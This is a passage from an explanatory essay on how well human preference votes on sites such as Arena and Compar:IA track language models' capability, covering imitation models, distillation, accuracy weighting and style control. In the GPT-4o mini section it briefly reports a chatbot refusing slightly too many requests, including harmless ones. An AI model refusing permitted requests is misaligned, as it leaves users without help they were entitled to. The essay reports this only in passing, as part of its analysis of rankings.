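The correlation in Huang and colleagues' study depends heavily on the model trained by GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first on both measures. Among the other nine models, the rank correlation falls to about 0.6, which is too low to rule out chance. Excluding the top model removes the largest difference in capability from the data, while people's votes on the other models stay the same.

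Statisticians call this restriction of range. Suppose that a benchmark measures capability perfectly, and that a model's rating is the sum of its capability and everything else voters respond to, such as tone. If the two parts are unrelated, the correlation between benchmark and rating is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_o^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of capability among the models compared, in rating points, and $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation of everything else. If $\sigma_o$ is 40 points and $\sigma_c$ is 100, as it might be among models of all kinds, the correlation is 0.93. Among a dozen leading models, $\sigma_c$ might be only 15 points, and the correlation would drop to 0.35 even with equally attentive voters.

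Given the same numbers, influences other than capability would put two models in the wrong order about 4% of the time if their capabilities differ by 100 points, and about 40% of the time if they differ by 15 points.

This helps explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found much stronger agreement than Feuer and colleagues did. The largest Llama 2 model had ten times as many parameters as the smallest, whereas Feuer and colleagues chose eight models all near the top. The gap between leading models has since shrunk, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and only 34 points separated first from fifteenth place on Arena in November 2026.

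Arena's list includes chatbots from early 2023, which almost any sensible measure would rank below current models, so a high correlation across the whole list is little evidence that preference rankings and benchmarks agree about the best few. Equally, a low correlation among leading models doesn't show that voters can't detect differences in capability, since they might still easily recognise a large one.

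### Arena and the benchmark indices

Single benchmarks cover narrow subjects, so it is fairer to compare Arena's overall ratings with an index that combines several. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. The fifth version of the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning.

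An index can predict votes through capability only if the capability differences it measures appear in answers to visitors' own prompts. Fradkin and colleagues tested this by having a language model score the factual accuracy of more than 250,000 Arena answers from 0 to 10. Across 106 models, average accuracy correlated at 0.66 with an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. On the models that both indices cover, the correlation was about 0.84 for Epoch AI's index and 0.76 for the Artificial Analysis index. The accuracy scores are a model's judgements, made without reference answers. A second model agreed with them on an estimated 81% of answers when the scores were grouped into low, middle and high.

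Models that do well on benchmarks also tend to give visitors more accurate answers. But differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy, and differences between answers from the same model accounted for the rest. When a visitor sees one answer from each model, the more capable model's answer may well be the less accurate of the two. A vote for the more accurate answer then counts against the more capable model, which is another reason why single votes are weak evidence of which model is more capable.

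Fradkin and colleagues also found that voters favoured models with higher index scores even after accounting for judged accuracy, length, formatting and tone. After these adjustments, a ten-point lead on the index was associated with an advantage equivalent to a 53% win rate. In a simpler version of the analysis, accounting for these features roughly halved the association between index scores and votes. Much of voters' preference for higher-scoring models therefore seems to come from greater accuracy and more attractive presentation. The study can't show how much of the remaining preference reflects capability, because developers may also put more work into the conversational manner of their best models.

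Those votes date from 2024 and 2025. Among the leading models of November 2026, the two rankings look quite different. The table combines Arena's ratings of 22 November with index scores from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November. The exception is Gemini 4 Argon's index score, which dates from 27 October. Most developers offer several effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering.

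| Model | Arena rating and setting | Arena rank | Index score and setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 (high) | 1 | 60 (top setting) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 (high) | 2 | 50 (high) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 (high) | 5 | 59 (top setting) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,502 (max) | 8 | First, at about 62 or more |

The rank correlation among these four models is −0.4, but four models are too few to be conclusive, as with Llama 2. The clearest reversal is between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. Argon is about 12 points behind on the index but 18 points ahead on Arena, which is an expected win rate of 53% under the formula. Arena's margins of error for leading models were about five points in September, so voters probably do slightly prefer Argon.

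The two rankings disagree even more about OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on the index, at about 62, but no OpenAI model is in Arena's top fifteen. GPT-6.2 Astra was only a few days old and may not have had enough votes. That doesn't explain the absence of GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) had placed level with the index's leader in September. Arena may not have rated that version, however. GPT-5.2 at its high setting is 108th on Arena, seven places below a March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o that is much weaker in mathematics and science.

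Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Arena describes its text leaderboard as a ranking for everyday chat, while most of the Intelligence Index consists of long professional tasks, such as changing code in a real software project or carrying out scientific analyses on a computer. A model could be the best at such work without its advantage showing when someone asks for travel advice. The index also includes AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of it and relies partly on comparing two models' work rather than checking it against known answers, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

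Preferences may agree better with the index when people judge demanding work. Artificial Analysis also runs AA-3D, in which models build interactive 3D scenes and people vote on them without knowing which model made each one. The top two models on the index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, also took the top two places on AA-3D, but in the opposite order. This is only one task, but it suggests that such models' low position on Arena isn't simply due to the use of human votes.

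Users may also be noticing faults that the index misses. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reviews GPT-6.2 Astra and users' reactions to it, describes the model as highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user wants. Most of the feedback Mowshowitz collected was negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the model's launch that the company needed to make its models nicer to work with. A user who marks a model down for misunderstanding a request is judging more than style, even if few benchmarks measure that kind of failure.

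### Arena ratings and hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* makes a narrower comparison, of factual reliability, using questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports accuracy (the share of all questions a model answers correctly) and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, which a model can lower by declining to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong.

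Two of Arena's leading models can be compared at the same effort settings. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort has a hallucination rate of 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, the highest of any model. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave no complete answer to the other 9%, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

That makes Arena's slight preference for Argon look like a preference for reliability, but versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Argon's net score is therefore at most 64, which, given its hallucination rate of 4%, means its accuracy is at most about 66%. Out of 100 questions, Fable gives at least 13 more correct answers than Argon, but also about ten more wrong ones. Arena's order matches the benchmark's if models are ranked by how rarely they give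 false answers, but not if they are ranked by accuracy or net score.

A low hallucination rate is also a poor measure of overall capability. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, presumably because it declines most of the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, also 4% after rounding, but that result is for the medium-effort version, while the high-effort version leads Arena.

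Hallucination rates can't explain why OpenAI's models are missing from Arena's top fifteen either. In September, GPT-6 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 51% on an earlier version of the questions, close to the 57% for Fable, which ranks eighth on Arena. Arena's visitors also choose their own questions, and may rarely ask the specialist questions on which these models guess.

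## Imitation models that were rated near ChatGPT but scored far below it

Nobody knows exactly how far apart the leading models are in ability on the prompts Arena's visitors submit, so a weak correlation between votes and benchmarks is hard to interpret. A clearer test compares two models that write alike but have a large, measured gap in ability. In 2023, researchers at UC Berkeley created such pairs by training small open models to imitate ChatGPT.

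Some groups had fine-tuned (further trained) a freely available model, usually Meta's LLaMA, on ChatGPT's answers, a technique called model imitation. Vicuna's developers put their model at 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) checked that conclusion with both human ratings and benchmarks.

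### Copying ChatGPT's answers

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA models (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The data came from three public sources: about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research dataset, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

About 70 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They saw the two answers in random order, didn't know which model had written which, and could call a tie. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted.

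The researchers also tested the models on the benchmarks MMLU, Natural Questions (short factual questions about topics covered in Wikipedia), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 20% to 15% after imitation training, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The broad imitation data didn't help on the other three benchmarks either, no matter how much the researchers used.

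What did improve was the resemblance to ChatGPT's style:

| Measure of style | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
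| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which shows roughly the closest match an imitation model could achieve. The imitation model had nearly reached that level in when it used lists, but its factual gap to ChatGPT had widened from 11 points to 16.

Gudibande and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about how "actor-critic" methods improve on one called REINFORCE. Both are ways for a program to learn from rewards by trial and error. Once the total reward is known, REINFORCE makes the actions that led to it more or less likely. That total depends a lot on luck, so learning is noisy. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, so that an action becomes more likely only if it does better than expected.

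ChatGPT's mostly correct answer explains that the critic reduces this noise. The copy's answer has the same layout, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. But its first list item contrasts the single critic of actor-critic methods with REINFORCE's "separate critic for each action", and REINFORCE has no critic. The third item describes REINFORCE as learning the policy and the actor separately, although they are the same thing. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate, which is a little harsh because the opening sentence is fine. Still, a reader who doesn't already know the subject would struggle to tell which answer to trust.

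### What the 70% figure leaves open

The 70% includes ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the imitation model's win rate against ChatGPT could be anywhere from 35% to 70%, so the gap between its ratings and its benchmark scores is less stark than the 70% suggests.

Even a rater who caught every factual error could have produced a similar figure. Suppose this rater had judged answers to Natural Questions and called a tie whenever both models were right or both were wrong. ChatGPT got 31% of the questions right, so the rater could prefer it on at most 31% of them and would rate the imitation model equal or better on at least 69%.

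A mathematics test would have shown a larger gap between the models. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) tested similar models at about the same time. ChatGPT solved 76% of school mathematics problems, while a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on ShareGPT conversations solved 27%. The same perfect rater would prefer ChatGPT on at least 49% of those problems, and so would rate the imitation model equal or better on at most 51%.

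The workers judged answers to general requests and saw neither kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues don't report checking how many of those 255 pairs of answers contained errors, so the experiment can't provide a detection rate. It does show that high ratings can coexist with weak benchmark scores. The style measurements offer a plausible reason, but the researchers didn't vary style while holding accuracy fixed.

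The human test also excluded coding prompts because crowdworkers can't reliably review code. In a sample of 50 ShareGPT requests, 16% involved coding. HumanEval therefore measured a skill that the raters weren't asked to assess.

Some of the praise was probably deserved. The base models often failed to follow instructions, but after imitation training they stayed on task. Users care a great deal about this improvement, but most of these benchmarks don't show it. The prompts for MMLU, Natural Questions and GSM8K start with three to six worked examples, which show even an untuned model what to do. The imitation models also produced less toxic text.

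The human ratings did reflect some differences in ability. They rose with the size of the base model, as the benchmark scores did, and levelled off quickly as the amount of imitation data grew. Both measures therefore indicated that a better base model helps and that adding more of this data doesn't, but they differed on how close the imitation models had come to ChatGPT.

When GPT-4 judged responses to the same prompts, its ratings showed the same two trends, though it favoured ChatGPT somewhat more than the crowd workers did. Using a model judge instead of the workers would have been cheaper, but it wouldn't have exposed the problem either.

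Imitation did raise accuracy when the examples matched the test. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 20% to 27%, closing seven points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Some of that gain may come from learning to answer in a few words, and some of the loss after broad imitation may come from learning to write conversationally. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that chat-style training conflicts with the format of the tests.

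The preprint of *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concluded that "model imitation is a false promise". The conference version softened this to the claim that imitation is useful for some purposes but falls short in many ways, which fits the results better.

### When the weaker model wins

Wang and colleagues challenge part of the Berkeley result. They trained LLaMA models on 12 datasets, some written by people and some by other models, and found that imitation data could improve benchmark scores. The table shows some of their results for the 13-billion-parameter model. The last column is the win rate against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4.

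| Model | MMLU | School mathematics | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA without further training | 42.3% | 14.5% | not tested |
| Trained on human-written reasoning examples | 44.2% | 40.0% | 6.0% |
| Trained on a mix of human-written data | 50.2% | 38.5% | 35.0% |
| Trained on ShareGPT conversations | 49.3% | 27.0% | 70.5% |
| ChatGPT | 67.9% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Wang and colleagues found that ShareGPT training closed roughly a quarter of the gap to ChatGPT on MMLU and a fifth in mathematics, whereas Gudibande and colleagues saw no gain on either. The test format may explain the difference on MMLU, because Wang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, which puts an untuned model at a disadvantage. It can't explain the mathematics result, because both teams supplied examples there. However, Wang and colleagues used more ShareGPT data, and they argue that imitation can bring significant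 improvements if the data covers enough skills.

But the two studies agree on preference judgements. The model trained on ShareGPT had twice the win rate of the one trained on the human-written mix, despite being no better on MMLU and much worse at mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that win rates correlated strongly with the number of different words in the answers, and most of the human-written datasets have short answers.

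In their most striking reversal, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture that included GPT-written answers had a win rate of 48.6%, against 43.4% for a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. Yet the larger model solved 60% of the mathematics problems and the smaller one 25%.

Wang and colleagues also asked 18 researchers and students whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning it met the request without significant errors or repetition. The larger model did better on this test. Asking whether an answer was acceptable seems to have drawn attention to errors that raters missed when asked which answer was better, although the raters also changed, from GPT-4 to people with relevant training.

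### The precedent in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation had already found that non-experts could misjudge good systems. WMT, the field's annual competition, ranked Chinese-to-English systems using judgements from crowdworkers, and English-to-German systems using judgements from a mix of researchers and translators. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate ten sets of translations in each direction from the 2020 competition, including sets written by people, for *Experts, Errors, and Context*.

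The professionals read each passage in the context of its document and marked up to five errors per segment (usually a sentence). A major error usually added five points to the penalty and a minor error one, except that minor punctuation errors added 0.1. A system's score was its average penalty, so the professionals didn't have to judge which translation sounded better overall.

The professionals ranked the translations very differently from the competition. The competition ranked one human translation from Chinese last of the nine it rated, but the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. For the other language pair, the competition ranked last a human translation that linguists had deliberately paraphrased as freely as possible. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers favour literal translations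 because these are easier to rate.

The rank correlation between the competition and the professionals, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.43 for English to German and −0.05 for Chinese to English. Leaving out the human translation raises the Chinese to English correlation to about 0.36, so much of the disagreement there came from the competition undervaluing that translation.

Raters' expertise seems to matter more than whether they mark errors or give simple ratings. Freitag and colleagues also asked crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals to rate translations from 0 to 6. The professionals' ratings produced almost the same ranking as the error marking, but the crowdworkers gave first place in Chinese to English to a system that came seventh by error marking. The comparison is imperfect because each segment got three professional ratings but only one from the crowd.

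Detailed marking still helped separate systems with similar ratings. Two Chinese-to-English systems that were nearly level on the professionals' simple scale were further apart once the translators counted errors. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) adds that raters need to see whole documents, because some errors are invisible in an isolated sentence.

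### Whether imitation can transfer ability

Later work on reasoning models shows that copying a stronger model can teach more than style, although the Berkeley result is sometimes taken to mean otherwise. A student model can learn from the steps that reasoning models write out as well as from their answers. Researchers usually call this "distillation".

The Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated using its reasoning model R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct solutions, the resulting model scored only 47.0%. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-R1*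 (2025), calls the first method, known as distillation, economical and effective.

Much less data can be enough for a strong student model. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that was already an assistant on 17,000 samples from R1. The number of AIME problems it solved, out of 30, rose from five to 17.

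Li and colleagues then damaged a smaller set of training examples to find out what the student was learning. Training on the intact examples raised its average on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. Examples with wrong final answers still raised it to 63.1%, and examples with 70% of their digits replaced by random ones raised it to 62.0%. But shuffling all the reasoning steps eliminated the gain, leaving the average at 56.1%.

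When two-thirds of the steps were deleted, the student resembled the Berkeley copies in that it picked up the manner of reasoning without becoming more accurate. It wrote about nine times as much as before training and used phrases associated with careful reasoning, such as "wait", 45 times as often, but its average accuracy fell to 53.5%.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tolerance of wrong answers across several families of models. Student models trained only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of those trained on correct solutions. Students also improved after training on problems they could already solve. Yu and colleagues infer that distillation mainly teaches a model to organise knowledge it already has, though they don't rule out that it also passes on some facts.

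That largely reconciles the two sets of results. Gudibande and colleagues also thought that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning helps it use that knowledge. A 2023 LLaMA model that had never learned what REINFORCE is couldn't learn it by imitating ChatGPT's tone. A recent Qwen model already knows a lot of mathematics, and working step by step helps it reach the answer.

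Imitation still fails fairly often. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) trained Qwen assistants of six sizes on teacher models' solutions to mathematics problems. Some teachers were no larger than their students. In most cases the students did worse than before this training, which earlier studies had missed because they compared students only with one another. The researchers then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead, and used only students smaller than their teachers. Imitation helped consistently on 10 or 11 of these tasks, depending on the teachers.

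The amount of training data also matters, especially for hard problems. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a small, carefully chosen set of reasoning examples scored 23% on AIME, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 59%.

Findings conflict on whether students reason like their teachers. *ReJump* (2025) found that students inherit habits such as exploring alternatives and checking their work, which can help in a number puzzle but hurt on more routine mathematics. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that distillation made students' reasoning less similar in structure to R1's.

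Li et al., Yu et al. and Kajitsuka et al. measured accuracy rather than preferences, so their results can't show whether people would notice the remaining gap between student and teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o as a judge to score students that learned from GPT-5-Chat. The student trained by plain imitation shared more phrases with its teacher but scored lower than one trained with a form of reinforcement learning, so copying a highly rated model's wording is evidently not enough to match its ratings.

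Developers now rarely rely on imitation alone. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that distillation gives a model its first reasoning habits, or a start in a new subject, before extensive reinforcement learning, and that its share of the final performance is shrinking. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* found that reinforcement learning does more to improve a model's first attempt at a problem, while distillation more efficiently extends what the model can solve in several attempts. A person comparing two chatbots usually sees one attempt from each, so they may not see some of what a model gained from distillation.

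## What voters reward in an answer

The workers who rated the Berkeley imitation models may have missed the errors, or noticed them but cared more about something else. Researchers can use large collections of votes to estimate how much accuracy matters to voters, because pairs of answers differ in accuracy, length and formatting by varying amounts. On Arena, an answer loses many votes for a serious error, but it loses fewer for a small error than it would gain by being longer.

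### How much accuracy counts

Fradkin and colleagues fitted a model of voters' choices to the 128,317 Arena comparisons mentioned earlier, holding back a tenth of them to test its predictions. The model gives each answer a value to the voter, which economists call utility. The voter tends to pick the answer with the higher utility, or rejects both if neither is good enough. In simplified form, the utility of an answer is

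$$U = \text{style} + \text{model} - a\,L(s) + \text{chance}$$

The style term is the sum of the effects of 13 features, such as length, lists, tables, emoji and tone. The model term is a separate value for each of the 105 language models, covering whatever voters like about its answers that the other terms don't capture. $L(s)$ is the utility an answer loses by scoring $s$ out of 10 for accuracy, and $a$, which averages one, is the weight a particular voter gives to accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues required the loss to grow as the score falls, but estimated the size of each step from the votes.

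The language model GLM 5.2 scored the answers for accuracy, with instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness. It gave a 5 to an answer that placed China's college entrance exam on the last weekend of June but then correctly listed recent dates of 7 and 8 June. It gave a 0 to an answer that claimed to have watched a video and made up the moment when a certain player came up to bat.

Differences in utility convert to win rates through the Bradley–Terry formula, just as differences in strength do. For the average voter, a perfect answer has a utility 0.29 higher than an answer scored 7, so it should win 1/(1 + e^−0.29), or 57%, of votes between the two. The table applies the estimated losses to other pairs of answers, assuming that the answers are otherwise alike and that the voter doesn't reject both.

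| Better answer | Worse answer | Better answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 10 | Scored 9 | 53% |
| Scored 10 | Scored 7 | 57% |
| Scored 7 | Scored 4 | 62% |
| Scored 7 | Scored 3 | 73% |
| Scored 4 | Scored 1 | 89% |

When two answers are equally accurate, one that is a standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, that is roughly three times as long. Fradkin and colleagues call accuracy the most valued attribute, which is right for bad answers, since no amount of formatting makes up for an accuracy score of 1, but less true for good ones. Raising accuracy from 7 to 10, also about one standard deviation, helps an answer less than making it one standard deviation longer. By these estimates, an answer scored 7 would narrowly beat one scored 10 that was a third as long.

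Many comparisons fall in that upper range. About 69% of the answers scored 7 or more, so both answers to a prompt would reach 7 in nearly half of comparisons even if their scores were unrelated.

The raw votes give a similar result. Fradkin and colleagues grouped the scores into low (0–3), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). When two answers fell into different groups, the more accurate one won 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win. In the simple voting model described earlier, voters would produce that rate if they noticed about 28% of errors and style favoured neither answer. The comparison is rough, because a voter may notice an error and vote for the answer anyway.

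Voters can reasonably prefer a slightly flawed answer. The scoring guide allows a minor error or an unsupported claim in an answer scored 6 or 7. Someone planning a weekend in Rome might spot a wrong closing time in one itinerary and still prefer it to an error-free but dull one. The small penalty near the top of the scale therefore doesn't show that voters are careless.

### Voters who seem to ignore accuracy

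Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer the less accurate answer fits the data equally well.

A version of the model with three groups of users predicted the held-out votes slightly better. In that version, 35% of users almost ignore accuracy, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average. If that is right, about a sixth of users account for most of accuracy's effect on the ratings.

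These may not be fixed types of people. The data rarely link votes to the same visitor, so the model treats each vote as if it came from a different person. Someone who carefully checks a tax calculation and later votes on a limerick would look like two users with different tastes. Voters also penalise inaccuracy less on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win. A shift of one standard deviation toward such prompts lowers a perfect answer's win rate against one scored 7 from 57% to 54%.

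Errors in the accuracy scores probably make voters seem less concerned with accuracy than they are. If GLM 5.2 marks down a correct answer and a well-informed voter picks it, the voter appears to have ignored accuracy. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rescored 1,400 of the comparisons. When each judge scored one answer above the other, they agreed on which was more accurate 84% of the time. They agreed less about middling answers, and Opus put only 46% of GLM's middle group in the same group. Mistakes that judges share with voters would make voters seem more concerned with accuracy than they are, because a vote for a confident falsehood that fools both counts as a vote for accuracy.

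Another limitation is that the votes date from 2024 and 2025, and the latest models are much better than those in the sample. Fradkin and colleagues collected answers to a different selection of prompts from ten models, most of them released in 2025, and 82% of the answers scored 7 or more. If voters still penalise errors in the same way, accuracy will decide fewer votes between current models, because more of their answers score in the range where an extra point hardly matters.

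### GPT-4o mini and style control

Arena's operators had to deal with the effect of style after a dispute in July 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, and early votes put it in Arena's top three. Few people had expected its ability to place it that high. LMSYS responded by publishing examples of the model's comparisons. Lambert read through them, especially those against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered two explanations in Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*. GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests.

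The following month, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control. The method starts by counting the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in each answer. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

Dividing by the sum makes the length difference proportional. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 40 and 20 tokens long, because one answer is then twice as long as the other.

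The method then normalises these figures, so that features can be compared, and adds them to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\zeta_A - \zeta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here each $z$ is the normalised difference in one feature, and each $\gamma$ is a coefficient measuring how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A program can fit the coefficients and the models' strengths together because each model's answers vary in length and formatting, so the votes show whether the same model does better when it writes more.

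LMSYS found a much larger coefficient for length (0.249) than for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) or bold text (0.019). On Arena's scale, one unit of the normalised length difference adds about 43 points, enough for the longer answer to win 56% of votes between equally strong models. One unit of the difference in lists adds only about five points.

Suppose voters split evenly between models A and B, but A's answers are always one unit longer. Ordinary ratings would rate the two models equally. Style control attributes part of A's success to length and rates A 43 points below B.

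Long answers usually contain more lists, which makes the separate coefficients for length and lists less informative. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. With both features included, the length coefficient had captured most of their shared association with votes.

Style control moved GPT-4o mini from sixth place to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from sixth to fourth. (Arena gives models the same rank when their ratings are too close to separate.) Grok-2 mini, another small model, dropped from sixth to 18th, and the top-ranked version of ChatGPT stayed first. On difficult prompts, style control moved GPT-4o mini from fourth to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first.

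Adjusting for formatting alone produced GPT-4o mini's whole drop to 11th, whereas adjusting for length alone moved it only to eighth. That supports Lambert's point about lists. However, style control doesn't adjust for refusals. A voter can fairly mark Claude down for refusing a harmless request, but that vote doesn't measure whether Claude could have answered correctly.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone to the four style features already adjusted for. A language model classified the tone of each answer on a scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In the adjusted ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

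The 64% is a raw win rate, so it also reflects every other difference between cheerful and neutral answers. After accounting for accuracy, length, emoji and the model that wrote the answer, Fradkin and colleagues found that a positive tone alone raised the average win rate only to about 51%. Tone can also be part of the task. In Arena's analysis, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

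### Whether the adjustment removes bias or quality

A longer answer may win because it is better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be good. If a strong model explains more because it understands more, style control may attribute some of its ability to length and rate it too low. Because the adjustment is based on votes on answers as the models wrote them, it can't show how voters would have judged the same content in a shorter answer or one without headings.

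Fradkin and colleagues' estimates rule out part of this objection. The longer answer wins 60% of the time even when both answers have the same accuracy score, so length isn't merely a sign of factual accuracy. But the judge that scored accuracy was told to ignore helpfulness. If one answer covers three side effects of a drug and another covers six, they can both score 10, and a voter who picks the fuller answer adds to the apparent effect of length.

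If voters' taste for formatting were only a bias, removing its effect should bring the voter ranking closer to a benchmark ranking based on correct answers. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested this with 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. They used only votes that picked a winner, and measured only the text visible at the time of each vote.

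Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ratings of 116 models, once for five kinds of formatting and once for formatting plus length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. The table gives each ranking's correlation with benchmarks that don't use votes.

| Benchmark | Models in common | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
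| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks. The full adjustment lowered it with six and raised it with one, a result based on only ten models. None of these changes is statistically significant. For the Epoch index, the effect of the formatting adjustment could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.08 to a rise of 0.05. The seven results also aren't independent, since many models appear in several of them. Still, if there were a large bias, adjusting for it should have noticeably raised the correlations. In *RSI Arena*,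 too, style control hardly changed the correlation with benchmark progress.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. On Compar:IA's leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the site's style control lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and dropped Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Neither model is among the 38 matched with the Epoch index, so comparing the rankings with that index can't show whether style control made these two models' ranks more accurate.

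It is also hard to isolate the effect of a single feature in the French votes. In the formatting adjustment, a standard deviation more bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning. The increase fell to 11% in the full adjustment, which would turn an even contest into about 53% to 47%. Using a greater variety of words had a larger effect, 17%, and was almost unrelated to the length of the answer. A varied vocabulary might reflect good writing or more specific information, but we can't tell which from the votes.

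After full adjustment, bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, and 3% higher odds when they voted after several. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that voters may rely less on visible structure once they have seen how each model handles corrections and follow-up questions. Alternatively, people who continue a conversation may differ from those who don't. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, and running experiments that vary an answer's formatting but not its content.

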